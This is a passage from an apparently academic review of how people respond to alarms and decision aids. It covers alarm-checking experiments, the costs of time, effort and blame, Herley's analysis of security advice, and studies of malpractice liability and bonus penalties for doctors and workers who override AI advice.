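People rarely ignored alarms when they could check them. In experiment 1, 12 of the 23 people in the two groups with the least accurate alarms ignored nearly all of them. In experiment 2, none of the 32 people in these groups did, and only two ignored more than half. They checked almost every alarm, even when nine in ten were false. Checking was also the most common response when 50% or 70% of alarms were true. At 90%, people more often followed the alarm at once, but no more than five of the 16 did so nearly every time. As a result, people made better decisions with inaccurate alarms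 than with accurate ones. They were correct 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were true, compared with 82% when 70% were true.

Experiments 3 and 4, with 60 students each, increased what people gave up to check, each in a different way. In experiment 3, people had to look at both temperature and pressure, so a check took about 14 seconds. In experiment 4, a check was as short as before, but people had a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each exchange took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points.

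A wrong decision leaves a person 4 points worse off than a correct one. Ignoring an alarm therefore risks an average loss of 4p, and following it without looking risks 4(1 − p). A check removes either risk, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than the risk it removes (plus, for someone who would otherwise follow the alarm, the time that following takes). The cost can be estimated from the length of a check and what people earned per second on their other tasks, with two seconds again allowed for a direct response:

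| Experiment | Length of a check | Estimated cost in points | Accuracy at which checking pays | Accuracy at which people mostly checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: basic check | 8 seconds | 0.9 | 22% to 83% | 10% to 70% |
| 3: longer check | 14 seconds | 1.5 | 39% to 67% | 10% to 70% |
| 4: third task | 8 seconds | 1.6 | 41% to 69% | 30% and 50% |

In experiment 2, people departed from what the payoffs favored mainly by checking alarms that were right only 10% of the time. The longer check in experiment 3 should have led people to ignore the 30% alarm as well and to follow the 70% alarm without checking, but the pattern of responses barely changed. Only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms. People checked somewhat less overall, and the drop was clearer for green lights than for alarms. Schuler's participants also kept checking when it wasn't worthwhile.

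The third task changed behaviour much more than the longer check did. At 70%, people mostly followed the alarm without checking. At 10%, they ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. They also checked fewer green lights. When green lights were right 93% of the time, people checked about 40% of them in experiment 2 and about 9% in experiment 4. Setting aside the effect of accuracy, the third task accounted for 13% of the variation in how often people checked alarms, compared with 3% for the longer check.

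The two changes should have had similar effects, since in theory a check lost participants about the same number of points under either one. The effects may have differed because the longer check lost participants few points in practice. Participants in experiment 3 placed about 59 correct orders, the same as those in the first block of experiment 2, so they must have made up the extra time. In experiment 4, a check meant neglecting two other tasks, one of which earned many points. People may therefore respond more to the work they would have to give up than to how long or tedious a check is. But the third task added mental strain as well as points to lose, and the experiment does not show which of these made people check less.

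Checking may also have lost people fewer points in experiment 2 than the table suggests. In the three groups with the least accurate alarms, people placed about 14 fewer orders per block than the matching groups in experiment 1. They lost 21 points as a result, or roughly half a point per alarm. At that rate, checking an alarm that is right 10% of the time gives a net loss of only about 0.1 points. What Manzey and colleagues call "over-checking" might therefore have come close to breaking even.

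Even so, people would accept a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of letting a faulty one pass, although either error lost them 2 points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may have feared misses because the story was set in a chemical plant, or that they may find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly following a machine than for wrongly ignoring it.

In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey (2013) tested the first suggestion by giving people a low-risk task and calling the aid an "assistant system". People still put a lot of effort into checking cues that were right 10% of the time and little into checking cues that were right 90% of the time. Günzler and Manzey therefore favour the explanation that people generally tend to act as the aid suggests.

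A dislike of misses fits the results of another experiment better. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) had 72 students look for the number 3 in blurred images. Students gained 10 points for a correct decision, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 2 points for taking a second look. One version of the aid was right 80% of the time whether it reported a target or not. Students using it took a second look more often when it reported no target. A tendency to go along with the aid cannot explain this difference, because both reports were equally reliable.

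If people checked the 10% alarms only because they disliked misses, how strongly they must have disliked them depends on how many points they lost by checking. If each check lost them 0.9 points, a miss must have felt like a loss of about 9 points instead of 4. But people who felt that way should have answered every alarm in experiment 1 that was right more than about 34% of the time, and four of the 12 people in the 50% group ignored nearly all of theirs. If each check lost them half a point, a miss need only have felt like a loss of 5 points, and the break-even probability in experiment 1 would be about 48%. A 5-point loss fits the varied behaviour in the 50% group better, although the two experiments used different people.

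### Perceived accuracy and trust

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, found that participants' estimates of an alarm's accuracy predicted how often they responded to it better than their trust in it did. Estimates given after practice had a correlation of 0.65 with response rates, compared with 0.35 for trust ratings. A further analysis found no sign that participants who thought an alarm was more accurate responded to it more often because they trusted it more.

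The two papers almost certainly describe the same people, so this is not a separate confirmation of experiment 1. Both report 56 participants (27 women and 29 men, with a mean age of 26.98) who used alarms with the same five levels of accuracy and earned the same points.

The estimates were reasonably accurate, though people overestimated the 10% alarm and underestimated the 70% and 90% alarms. The correlation of 0.65 is weaker evidence about belief than it looks. It pools all five groups, so it arises partly because people with better alarms both gave higher estimates and answered more often. Participants also saw the true figures after making their estimates, so during the main task they may have acted on those figures rather than their own estimates.

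Trust ratings, by contrast, were lowest for the alarm that was right half the time and higher for both better and worse alarms, particularly the better ones. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alarm was. Someone whose alarm is wrong nine times in ten can be quite confident that it is false when it sounds, and can report some trust in it while ignoring it every time. Testing for a linear relationship between trust and responding would largely miss such a pattern, so the result does not rule out a role for other kinds of trust, which a single rating could not distinguish.

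## Unstated costs: time, effort, blame and liability

An implicit cost is one that the instructions and stated payoffs leave out. It can influence a choice only if it is larger for one option than for another. For example, a nurse may leave a monitor's alarm unanswered to avoid the walk to the bed, but resentment at having monitors on the ward cannot explain that choice, because the nurse feels it whether or not they answer.

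"Implicit" describes how somebody presented the task, and such a cost can be quite definite, like the minerals that players in the mining game lost by leaving the drill. Other implicit costs, such as the fear of a complaint, appear in no score at all. They fall into four kinds:

| Cost of | Examples | Option it makes less attractive |
|---|---|---|
| carrying out the advice | walking to the bed, putting on gloves | following |
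| checking the advice | opening another screen, reading a scan again | checking |
| leaving other work | restarting a count of medicines | following and checking |
| being held responsible | a complaint, a lawsuit, a smaller bonus | whichever one other people would blame |

Researchers can measure an implicit cost independently by timing the response and valuing that time by what the person earns from other work. They can also change the cost, for instance by moving safety equipment closer, and see whether behaviour changes.

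### Following and checking

The costs of following and checking have different effects. In the running example, an alarm is right 69% of the time and an unprotected event costs 20. Someone who ignores an alarm therefore loses 13.85 on average, and someone who follows it pays the cost of protection. Someone who checks first pays for the check every time and for protection only when the alarm is true:

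| Cost of protecting | Cost of checking | Follow | Check first | Ignore | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 4.46 | 13.85 | check |
| 5 | 4 | 5.00 | 7.46 | 13.85 | follow |
| 15 | 1 | 15.00 | 11.38 | 13.85 | check |
| 15 | 4 | 15.00 | 14.38 | 13.85 | ignore |

When alarms become hard to check, people should fall back on whichever response is less burdensome without a check. They should follow alarms blindly if protection is easy and ignore them if it is difficult. The same applies to an AI recommendation that takes one click to accept but ten minutes to verify. People who accept nearly every such recommendation may only be avoiding the ten minutes, though a designer might conclude that they trust the AI too much.

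In an experiment that varied the costs of errors and verification, 16 adults aged 18 to 28 and 16 aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. When errors cost more, participants less often accepted the aid's answer without counting for themselves, as the payoffs imply, and the younger group adjusted more than the older one. According to the published abstract, participants accepted more answers when verification cost less, which is the opposite of what the payoffs in the table imply. Either the participants departed from the payoffs or the abstract reports the direction backwards, so the experiment is poor evidence about checking.

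### The effort of obeying a warning

Experiments on safety warnings suggest that people are more likely to follow a warning when doing so takes little effort. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) summarises several of them. In 1989, Wogalter and colleagues put up a sign saying that a door was broken and could injure people. The sign had virtually no effect unless another door was only several feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball led more players to wear goggles only when goggles were available beside the courts. Dingus and colleagues found in 1993 that warnings on bottles of spray cleaner led more people to wear gloves only if the gloves came with the bottle.

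The sign on the door was equally believable wherever the other door was, so its accuracy cannot explain why people obeyed it in one place and not in another, but the break-even rule can. Suppose someone puts the chance of injury at 1 in 1,000 and would give up two hours to avoid being injured. That person should accept a detour of up to about 7 seconds, which is enough to reach a door several feet away but not one 30 seconds away at the end of a corridor. If a more convincing sign tripled the estimated chance of injury, the limit would rise to about 22 seconds, and the person should still use the broken door rather than walk to the far one.

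However, these experiments may have changed more than the effort required. A box of goggles beside the court also reminds players of the sign and suggests that other players wear them. Someone with no gloves nearby cannot obey the warning without going to buy some, which is a much larger obstacle than a few seconds of effort.

McKenna (1988), in *Warning compliance*, varied effort and other people's behaviour separately. Participants doing a chemistry task read a warning that told them to wear a safety mask and gloves. Fewer complied when complying took more effort. Compliance also rose when participants saw one other person comply and fell when they saw one fail to comply, whether the effort was large or small. Participants may have taken the other person's behaviour as a hint about the danger, or they may have disliked being the only one in a mask, which, unlike taking a hint, would be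 an implicit cost.

People in these experiments complied less with a warning when following it was burdensome. None of the experiments varied how reliable the warning was, so they don't show whether people would ignore a more reliable one just as often.

### Time spent setting up an aid

An aid can also go unused because starting it takes too long. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) gives the example of multiplying 28 by 34. A computer does this millions of times faster than a person, but writing the program takes longer than working out the answer by hand.

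Kirlik's main case was an autopilot in a simulated helicopter. Participants flew a scout helicopter over partly forested terrain in 30-minute sessions, earning points for delivering cargo and engaging enemy craft. They also typed commands to four other helicopters. The scout coasted to a stop whenever its pilot let go of the controls to type, so the designers expected people who worked alone to turn on the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards.

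None of the five people who worked alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one almost never. The other two used both modes but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times. Kirlik noticed that engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while typing usually took only 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the commands were also urgent, and a delay could mean losing a helicopter for the rest of the session.

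Kirlik then calculated which policy would have earned the most. In the model, the autopilot earns 1 unit per second and a person flying by hand earns M units. Typing takes 10 seconds on average and follows about 40 seconds without typing. Someone who always uses the autopilot earns 1 unit per second, and someone who never uses it earns 0.8 × M, because the scout stands still during the typing. For a person who switches, the average comes to

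(10 + 40 × M − P × E) / (51 + E)

where E is the time needed to engage the autopilot and P is the penalty for each second that typing has to wait. The 51 seconds are made up of flying, typing and one second to disengage. For a pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot (M = 1.4), the policies earn these amounts per second:

| Time to engage | Switch, no penalty for delay | Switch, penalty of 5 per second | Never use autopilot | Always use autopilot |
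|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 2 seconds | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 seconds | 1.20 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 8 seconds | 1.12 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Engaging the real autopilot took about 8 seconds. Even without a penalty for delay, this pilot would have gained nothing by switching, and with the penalty of 5 they would have lost more than half their earnings.

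At that engagement time and penalty, switching is not the best policy for any value of M. If the person flies more than 25% better than the autopilot, they should never use it, and otherwise they should always use it. Improving the autopilot could therefore move someone from never using it to always using it, but could not get them to use it as its designers intended unless it were also quicker to start. The three people who stuck almost entirely to one mode may have been behaving sensibly.

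The autopilot had other drawbacks besides set-up time. It flew at no more than 75% of full speed and used more fuel than manual flight, and the map cursor was too coarse to send the scout to an exact spot. People may have avoided it for those reasons, and Kirlik did not shorten the set-up time to see whether behaviour changed. Kirlik also assumed the penalty for delayed typing, which nobody had measured. He presents the model as an account of what a well-adapted operator would do and makes no claim about how the five people decided. A 1985 flight simulation by Berg and Sheridan gives the model some outside support. According to Kirlik, its participants were reluctant to use an autopilot because the benefits did not justify the time and effort of engaging it.

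People seem to have responded to the work waiting for them, as in the chemical-plant experiments, where adding a third task reduced checking more than making the check longer did.

### Advice that costs more than the harm it prevents

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applies this reasoning to computer security. Security experts often complain that people choose weak passwords and ignore warnings out of laziness. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that rejecting this advice is rational because following it takes more time than it saves. Suppose that an attack harms a fraction of users each year, that each victim loses H hours, and that the advice lowers the fraction by Δp. The advice is then worth following only if

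yearly cost of following it < Δp × H

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average user loses 6 minutes a year. Even advice that prevented every such attack would save the average user time overall only if following it took less than about one second a day.

Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. Experts advised users to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake, such as a digit 1 in place of a letter l. Herley estimates that 0.37% of users fall victim each year. If each victim spends 10 hours recovering, the average loss across all users is 2.22 minutes a year. Inspecting addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. With 180 million American adults online and their time valued at twice the minimum wage, the inspections would cost $15.9 billion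 a year, compared with $96 million for victims' recovery time.

(One of the figures is too generous to the advice. Herley allows 0.36 seconds a day for advice that halves the risk of phishing, but that is what eliminating the risk would be worth. Halving it is worth 0.18 seconds.)

Counting stolen money makes little difference because the loss per user is small. Herley estimates direct phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Banks usually refund the money, so users themselves may lose almost nothing.

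Browsers show certificate warnings when they cannot confirm a site's identity. Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms. People who ignore them are responding to poor accuracy, so their behavior can be explained without an implicit cost.

Herley's phishing figures justify ignoring standing advice much more readily than ignoring an alarm. Advice that takes a minute a day would use more time than it saved even if it worked perfectly, so making it more reliable would give users no reason to follow it. This is because the advice applies every day, whether or not there is any danger. A warning that appears only on suspicious pages takes a minute only when it appears. If a successful attack takes up 10 hours of the victim's time and a minute's inspection prevents it, inspecting the page saves time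 on average whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 600. Inspection is then worthwhile even if 99% of the warnings are false.

They also depend on victims losing only 10 hours. Someone whose bank refused a refund might lose their savings. If that were as bad as losing about 1,640 hours, most of a working year, a minute a day would be worthwhile at the same 0.37% risk, assuming the advice worked perfectly. The risk may also be low partly because people already take some care. With a 10-hour loss, it would have to rise to 61% a year to justify a minute a day, which is hardly plausible, but only to about 1% to justify a one-second glance each day. The case against quick habits is therefore much weaker than the case against slow ones.

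Herley acknowledges that much security advice is beneficial and that nobody has good data on how often most attacks succeed. Without that data, it is hard to say whether users reject advice for the reasons Herley gives, because they cannot have calculated the risk from figures that experts don't have. A person who had found that skipping the advice never led to trouble would also reject it, and would continue to do so if attacks became common, at least until one succeeded.

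The burden of following one piece of advice also depends on how many others there are. One official American list contained 51 security tips, most of them a page or more long. Herley estimates that a typical user has 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so a rule against reusing passwords would nearly quadruple the number to remember. Each rule may seem easy to follow to the person who writes it, but users' effort is limited, and attention to one rule leaves less for the others.

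### How blame moves the break-even probability

Unlike time and effort, blame usually depends on how a decision turns out. A doctor who overrides an AI and is right may never have to explain the decision. Blame is therefore part of the payoff for a particular mistake, and it can raise or lower the break-even probability.

Suppose that an AI recommends a treatment, that a wrong decision of either kind costs a doctor 10 points, and that a right one costs nothing. The doctor should follow the recommendation if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Now add 10 points of blame to one of the mistakes or to both:

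| Extra blame for | Break-even probability | Advice right 40% of the time | Advice right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither mistake | 0.50 | override | follow |
| overriding correct advice | 0.33 | follow | follow |
| following wrong advice | 0.67 | override | override |
| both mistakes | 0.50 | override | follow |

Without blame, the better aid leads the doctor to a different decision than the other aid does. If other people blame the doctor for only one of the mistakes, the doctor should treat both aids alike.

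Fear of blame is common in radiology, where much of the research on AI and liability has been done. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of respondents. In a European survey reported in the same article, 41% expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, which would make it easy to show later that a radiologist had overruled a correct finding.

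### How people judge doctors who override AI

Legal scholars once expected liability to discourage doctors from following AI, because malpractice law favours standard care and a doctor who accepted an unusual recommendation would seem to be taking a risk. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 with a representative sample of American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks.

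Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

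Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. In German courts, medical experts appointed by the judge have a large influence on the verdict, so the researchers asked physicians as well as the general public. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning less blame:

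| Group | Followed AI, standard dose | Followed AI, unusual dose | Overrode AI, standard dose | Overrode AI, unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

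In 2020, Americans rated a doctor's choice of either dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose raised ratings by only 0.68 points. The AI's support mattered nearly twice as much as following normal practice, contrary to what the legal scholars had expected.

In the repeat, the AI's support raised Americans' ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the result as a replication, and the pattern did recur, but the two experiments give quite different estimates of how much blame a doctor avoids by following AI. Public attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from the samples and the way they answered. The repeat used another survey company and slightly different wording, and excluded nearly half of its American participants.

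When the AI recommended the unusual dose, it made little difference whether the doctor accepted. Americans preferred acceptance by 0.54 points in 2020 but by only 0.13 points in 2023, a gap that was not statistically reliable. The German groups showed no reliable difference either. Liability therefore seems to encourage doctors to follow conventional advice and to leave them fairly free to accept or reject unconventional advice. These results show little sign that liability deters doctors from following AI.

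Because the patient always came to harm, these ratings correspond to the two mistakes in the calculation above, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice. As a rough illustration, suppose that blame is proportional to how far a rating falls below 7. For standard advice in 2020, a doctor would then get 1.23 points of blame for following and 3.13 for overriding, so a doctor who cared only about blame should follow the advice if it was at least 28% likely to be right. With the 2023 ratings, the threshold is 41%.

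Tobia and colleagues measured how people judge a doctor after a patient has been harmed, but they note that the doctor's total risk also depends on how likely harm is. A doctor who is almost certain that the AI is mistaken should still overrule it, since a healthy patient has little reason to sue.

These surveys also differ from real trials, where jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Most claims settle before reaching a jury. All the participants judged the same cancer case, in which the hospital already used the AI routinely. Their ratings show what doctors might have reason to fear, but not whether that fear changes doctors' decisions.

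### Missed findings and second readings

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that missing an abnormality the AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it "with no AI in the first place". An AI meant to help radiologists can therefore make disagreeing with it riskier for them, even if it does not change what they would see on the scan.

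Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in earlier work by the same team, mock jurors were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable if they knew the AI's error rates. The AI's accuracy could therefore affect radiologists' decisions through how they expect others to judge them. A radiologist can dismiss a flag with less fear of blame if jurors would know that most of the AI's flags are false, but when jurors would know only that the AI flagged the scan, its accuracy makes no difference to that fear.

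Showing that one has checked can also reduce blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In the version where the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% of mock jurors faulted the radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. That fell to 53% in the version where the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

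Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion, so the second reading protected the radiologist without helping the patient. A second reading can therefore benefit a radiologist even if it never changes a diagnosis, and the earlier calculations of the value of checking leave out this benefit. But it also takes time on every scan, because the radiologist has to do the first reading before knowing what the AI will report.

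Suppose one scan in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit over a finding that the AI flagged and the radiologist dismissed, and that being found at fault is as bad as losing 500 hours of work. Reading twice lowers the chance of that verdict by 22 percentage points, which is worth about 40 seconds of work per scan. If the second reading takes longer than that, a radiologist who considers only their own time and liability is better off reading once. They can then lower their legal risk by agreeing with the AI whenever they are in doubt.

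### Lower bonuses for overriding AI

Employers can create similar pressure without any lawsuit. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports on a controlled experiment by researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin. Managers paid lower bonuses to people who used their own judgement instead of following an AI's advice, even though they had worked harder and made better decisions. The researchers concluded that fear of being penalised leads employees to rely too much on AI and disregard their own expertise.

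This kind of penalty is more powerful than blame for a bad outcome, because good judgement does not protect against it. In the earlier example, a wrong decision of either kind costs 10 points. If overriding the AI also costs B points whatever happens, a person should follow the advice when

p > (10 − B) / 20

A penalty of 4 points lowers the break-even probability from 0.50 to 0.30. A 10-point penalty lowers it to zero, so the person gains nothing by overriding advice they know is wrong. TechRadar does not give the size of the bonuses, so it is unclear how close the managers came to this point.

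An organisation with such a penalty would also find it hard to discover the mistake. If employees follow nearly all of the AI's recommendations, they will rarely override it and turn out to be right, so managers who look at the record will see little evidence that anyone's judgement was better than the AI's.

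## Departures from the payoff rule: too little use and too much

In some experiments, people use an aid less than would best serve their own goals, even though agreeing with it takes no more time than overruling it and nobody assigns blame afterwards. Researchers call this disuse. In other experiments, people pay more for advice than it earns them, or accept wrong answers that they could have caught. Time, effort and blame explain some of this behaviour. The rest could come from wrong beliefs about accuracy, distrust of machines or pride in one's own judgement.

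### Good aids that people underuse

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, had 127 people decide whether a signal was present, both with and without a diagnostic aid. The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between participants. Performance with the aid was always below the best possible, and it fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

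The best possible performance comes from a calculation in the study's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. The aid's report changes how likely a signal is, so a person should use a lower cutoff for saying "present" after the aid reports a signal and a higher one after it reports none. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best cutoff is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the probability of a signal given the aid's report, d′ is the person's own sensitivity, and c is the distance from the neutral cutoff in standard deviations.

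A person with d′ = 1 is right 69% of the time alone when half of the trials contain a signal. If an aid that is right 85% of the time reports a signal, the person's best cutoff is 1.73 standard deviations below neutral, and they should overrule the aid only about 3% of the time. If the aid is right 60% of the time, the best cutoff is 0.41 standard deviations below neutral, and they should overrule it about a third of the time. A harder task lowers d′, which moves the best cutoff further from neutral.

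The best hit rate is an average over the signals that the aid detects and those that it misses:

hit rate = H × Φ(d′/2 − c₁) + (1 − H) × Φ(d′/2 − c₂)

Here H is the aid's hit rate, c₁ is the cutoff after the aid reports a signal, c₂ is the cutoff after it reports none, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. Replacing H with the aid's false alarm rate and d′/2 with −d′/2 gives the pair's false alarm rate. The two rates together give the highest d′ the person and the aid can reach as a pair.

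The formula also shows why the shortfall could be largest with the best aids. Suppose that someone shifts the cutoff by 0.41 whichever aid they have. The table gives the share of correct answers on a hard task, where the person alone is right 69% of the time, and on an easier one, where the figure is 84%:

| Aid is right | Hard task, best possible | Hard task, fixed shift | Easier task, best possible | Easier task, fixed shift |
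|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| 85% | 85.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| 96% | 96.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 91.2% |

This person treats all three aids alike. On the hard task, this is ideal with the poorest aid but lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points with the best one. On the easier task, the loss with the best aid is only about 5 points. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that disuse results from people's failure to depend more on an aid when it is better or when the task is harder.

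In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley used aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance and the poorest one did not. But people using the poorest aid came closest to the best performance their aid allowed, because it deserved little weight anyway. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), previous research suggests that people use a "sluggish" cutoff, which moves in the right direction after each report from the aid but not far enough.

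The effort of following the aid is unlikely to explain why people used the best aids too little. Participants have to answer on every trial, and giving the aid's answer takes no more work than giving a different one. On a hard task it probably takes less, so people who wanted to avoid effort should have used the best aids more than the formula recommends.

The benchmark may be somewhat too demanding, however, because it assumes that people know the aid's accuracy and their own, and that the aid's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If the same images mislead both, the person's own evidence is less useful for catching the aid's mistakes, and the pair cannot do as well as the formula implies. But on the hard task in the table, a person could reach 96% just by copying the best aid, so an overly demanding benchmark explains little of the shortfall there.

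### Betting on basketball

In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022), people decided whether to bet that their team would win each of a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. One group got advice from a more reliable AI, another from a less reliable AI, and a third got none. The advice improved people's decisions, but they gave it less weight than it deserved. People with the more reliable AI were more likely than those with the less reliable one to follow advice to pass, but no more likely to follow advice to bet.

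The payoffs could explain this difference, because they encouraged people to take risks. Suppose a winning bet earns 2 points and a losing bet loses 1, so that betting gains points on average whenever the chance of winning is above one third. If the AI recommends a bet, the person should bet whether the AI is right 60% or 90% of the time. If the weaker AI recommends passing, a bet would still win 40% of the time, so the person should bet anyway. If the better AI recommends passing, a bet would win only 10% of the time, so the person should pass. A sensible bettor would therefore respond to the AI's accuracy only when it recommended passing.

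This explains why accuracy mattered for one kind of advice and not the other, but not why people undervalued the advice overall. Gamblers may, for example, enjoy betting or think they know the teams better than the AI does.

### Choosing whose answers to be paid for

Some experimenters show the aid's answers only after people have given their own, so that choosing the aid neither adds nor saves effort. Participants then choose whether to be paid for their own answers or for those of an aid that is right more often. In a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues in which the aid's decisions came last, 67% of college students chose to ignore the aid. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments on a visual detection task with nearly 275 students, who also tended to rely on themselves.

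*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) lists three ways people can err in deciding whether to use an automated aid. They may not realise they can choose between the aid and their own judgement, they may misjudge how well each would do, or they may knowingly pick the option with the lower expected outcome. Later papers call the third an intent error.

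Whether an intent error is really an error depends on what the person wants. Suppose the aid's answers would earn a student 50 cents more than the student's own. If the student would give up a dollar to be paid for their own work, they should turn the aid down.

Pride of this kind should be stronger in people who have put more of themselves into the task. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) hypothesised that people become less willing to use automation as their personal investment in doing well without it grows. They call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

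Changing the size of the reward can help to distinguish pride from misjudged accuracy. Let p be how often a person thinks the aid is right, q how often they think they are right themselves, and R how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one. If using the aid also has an implicit cost D, the person should choose the aid when

(p − q) × R > D

People who know the aid is better but prefer to use their own answers should switch to it once R is large enough. A larger R makes the aid look even worse to people who think they are better than it, so they have no reason to switch at any reward.

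In *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, Cornelius (2025) had participants simulate soldiers' decisions about whether to fire, with 0, 3 or 6 credit points available for correct decisions. Some participants had advice from a machine that never made a mistake. A perfect aid simplifies the choice between its judgement and one's own, because anyone who believes its record must expect it to do at least as well as they would. But when no points are at stake, even a slight preference for one's own judgement is enough reason to reject the aid.

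### False alarms and misses treated alike

Accuracy is harder to judge when an aid makes two kinds of error that do different amounts of harm. Ugarov and colleagues, whose formula for the value of a warning appeared earlier, tested 207 subjects in two rounds, in 2021 and 2025. Each subject started with $25 and would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. Subjects knew the chance of a black ball, which ranged from 10% to 50%.

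The warnings were hints from cartoon gremlins. The computer picked one gremlin at random from a group of two to seven, which could include honest ones, some that always said "black" and some that always said "white". Subjects could see how many of each type were in the group, so they could work out the hint's false alarm and miss rates without first using it. They made protection decisions without a hint and then with one, estimated the chance of a black ball after each possible hint, and finally stated how much they would pay for a hint, up to $5.

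The experimenters used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to encourage honest offers. The computer draws a price at random, and the person buys the hint at that price only if they offered at least as much. Someone who offers more than the hint's true value may buy it at a loss, and someone who offers less may miss a bargain.

The two kinds of error have very different effects on what a hint is worth to someone who cares only about the average payoff:

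| Chance of a black ball | All gremlins honest | One in three always says "black" | One in three always says "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $1.67 | $0.00 |

False alarms can make a hint worthless when black balls are rare, because they lead to a lot of needless protection, and misses can make it worthless when black balls are common. But subjects' offers for hints fell by about the same amount for either kind of error, whatever the chance of a black ball. The offers were close to the correct values on average, but only 22% were within 50 cents of the correct value.

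As a result, when the chance of a black ball was 10% or 20%, subjects offered 61 cents too much on average for hints whose only errors were false alarms. When it was 30% or 50%, they offered 44 cents too little for such hints, although the evidence for this second figure is weaker. (One summary sentence in the paper says that subjects underpaid for hints that only missed black balls when black balls were common, but its table shows that they overpaid by 40 cents.)

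Subjects showed the same confusion when deciding whether to pay for protection. If a group has only honest gremlins and ones that always say "black", a hint of "white" must be true. Even so, 28% of subjects paid for protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest. When asked to explain their strategy, 70 of 206 subjects mentioned the presence or percentage of dishonest gremlins. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many subjects considered how many gremlins were dishonest but not which way they lied.

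The researchers also tested five other explanations: attitudes to risk, overweighting small probabilities, anchoring on earlier rounds, a liking for information that changes nothing, and offers that allow for one's own later mistakes. None explained the whole pattern, although overweighting small probabilities could explain part of it when black balls were rare. Wrong beliefs also contributed. When the researchers took account of each subject's own probability estimates, the effect of irrelevant false alarms on protection shrank by about 40% but did not disappear.

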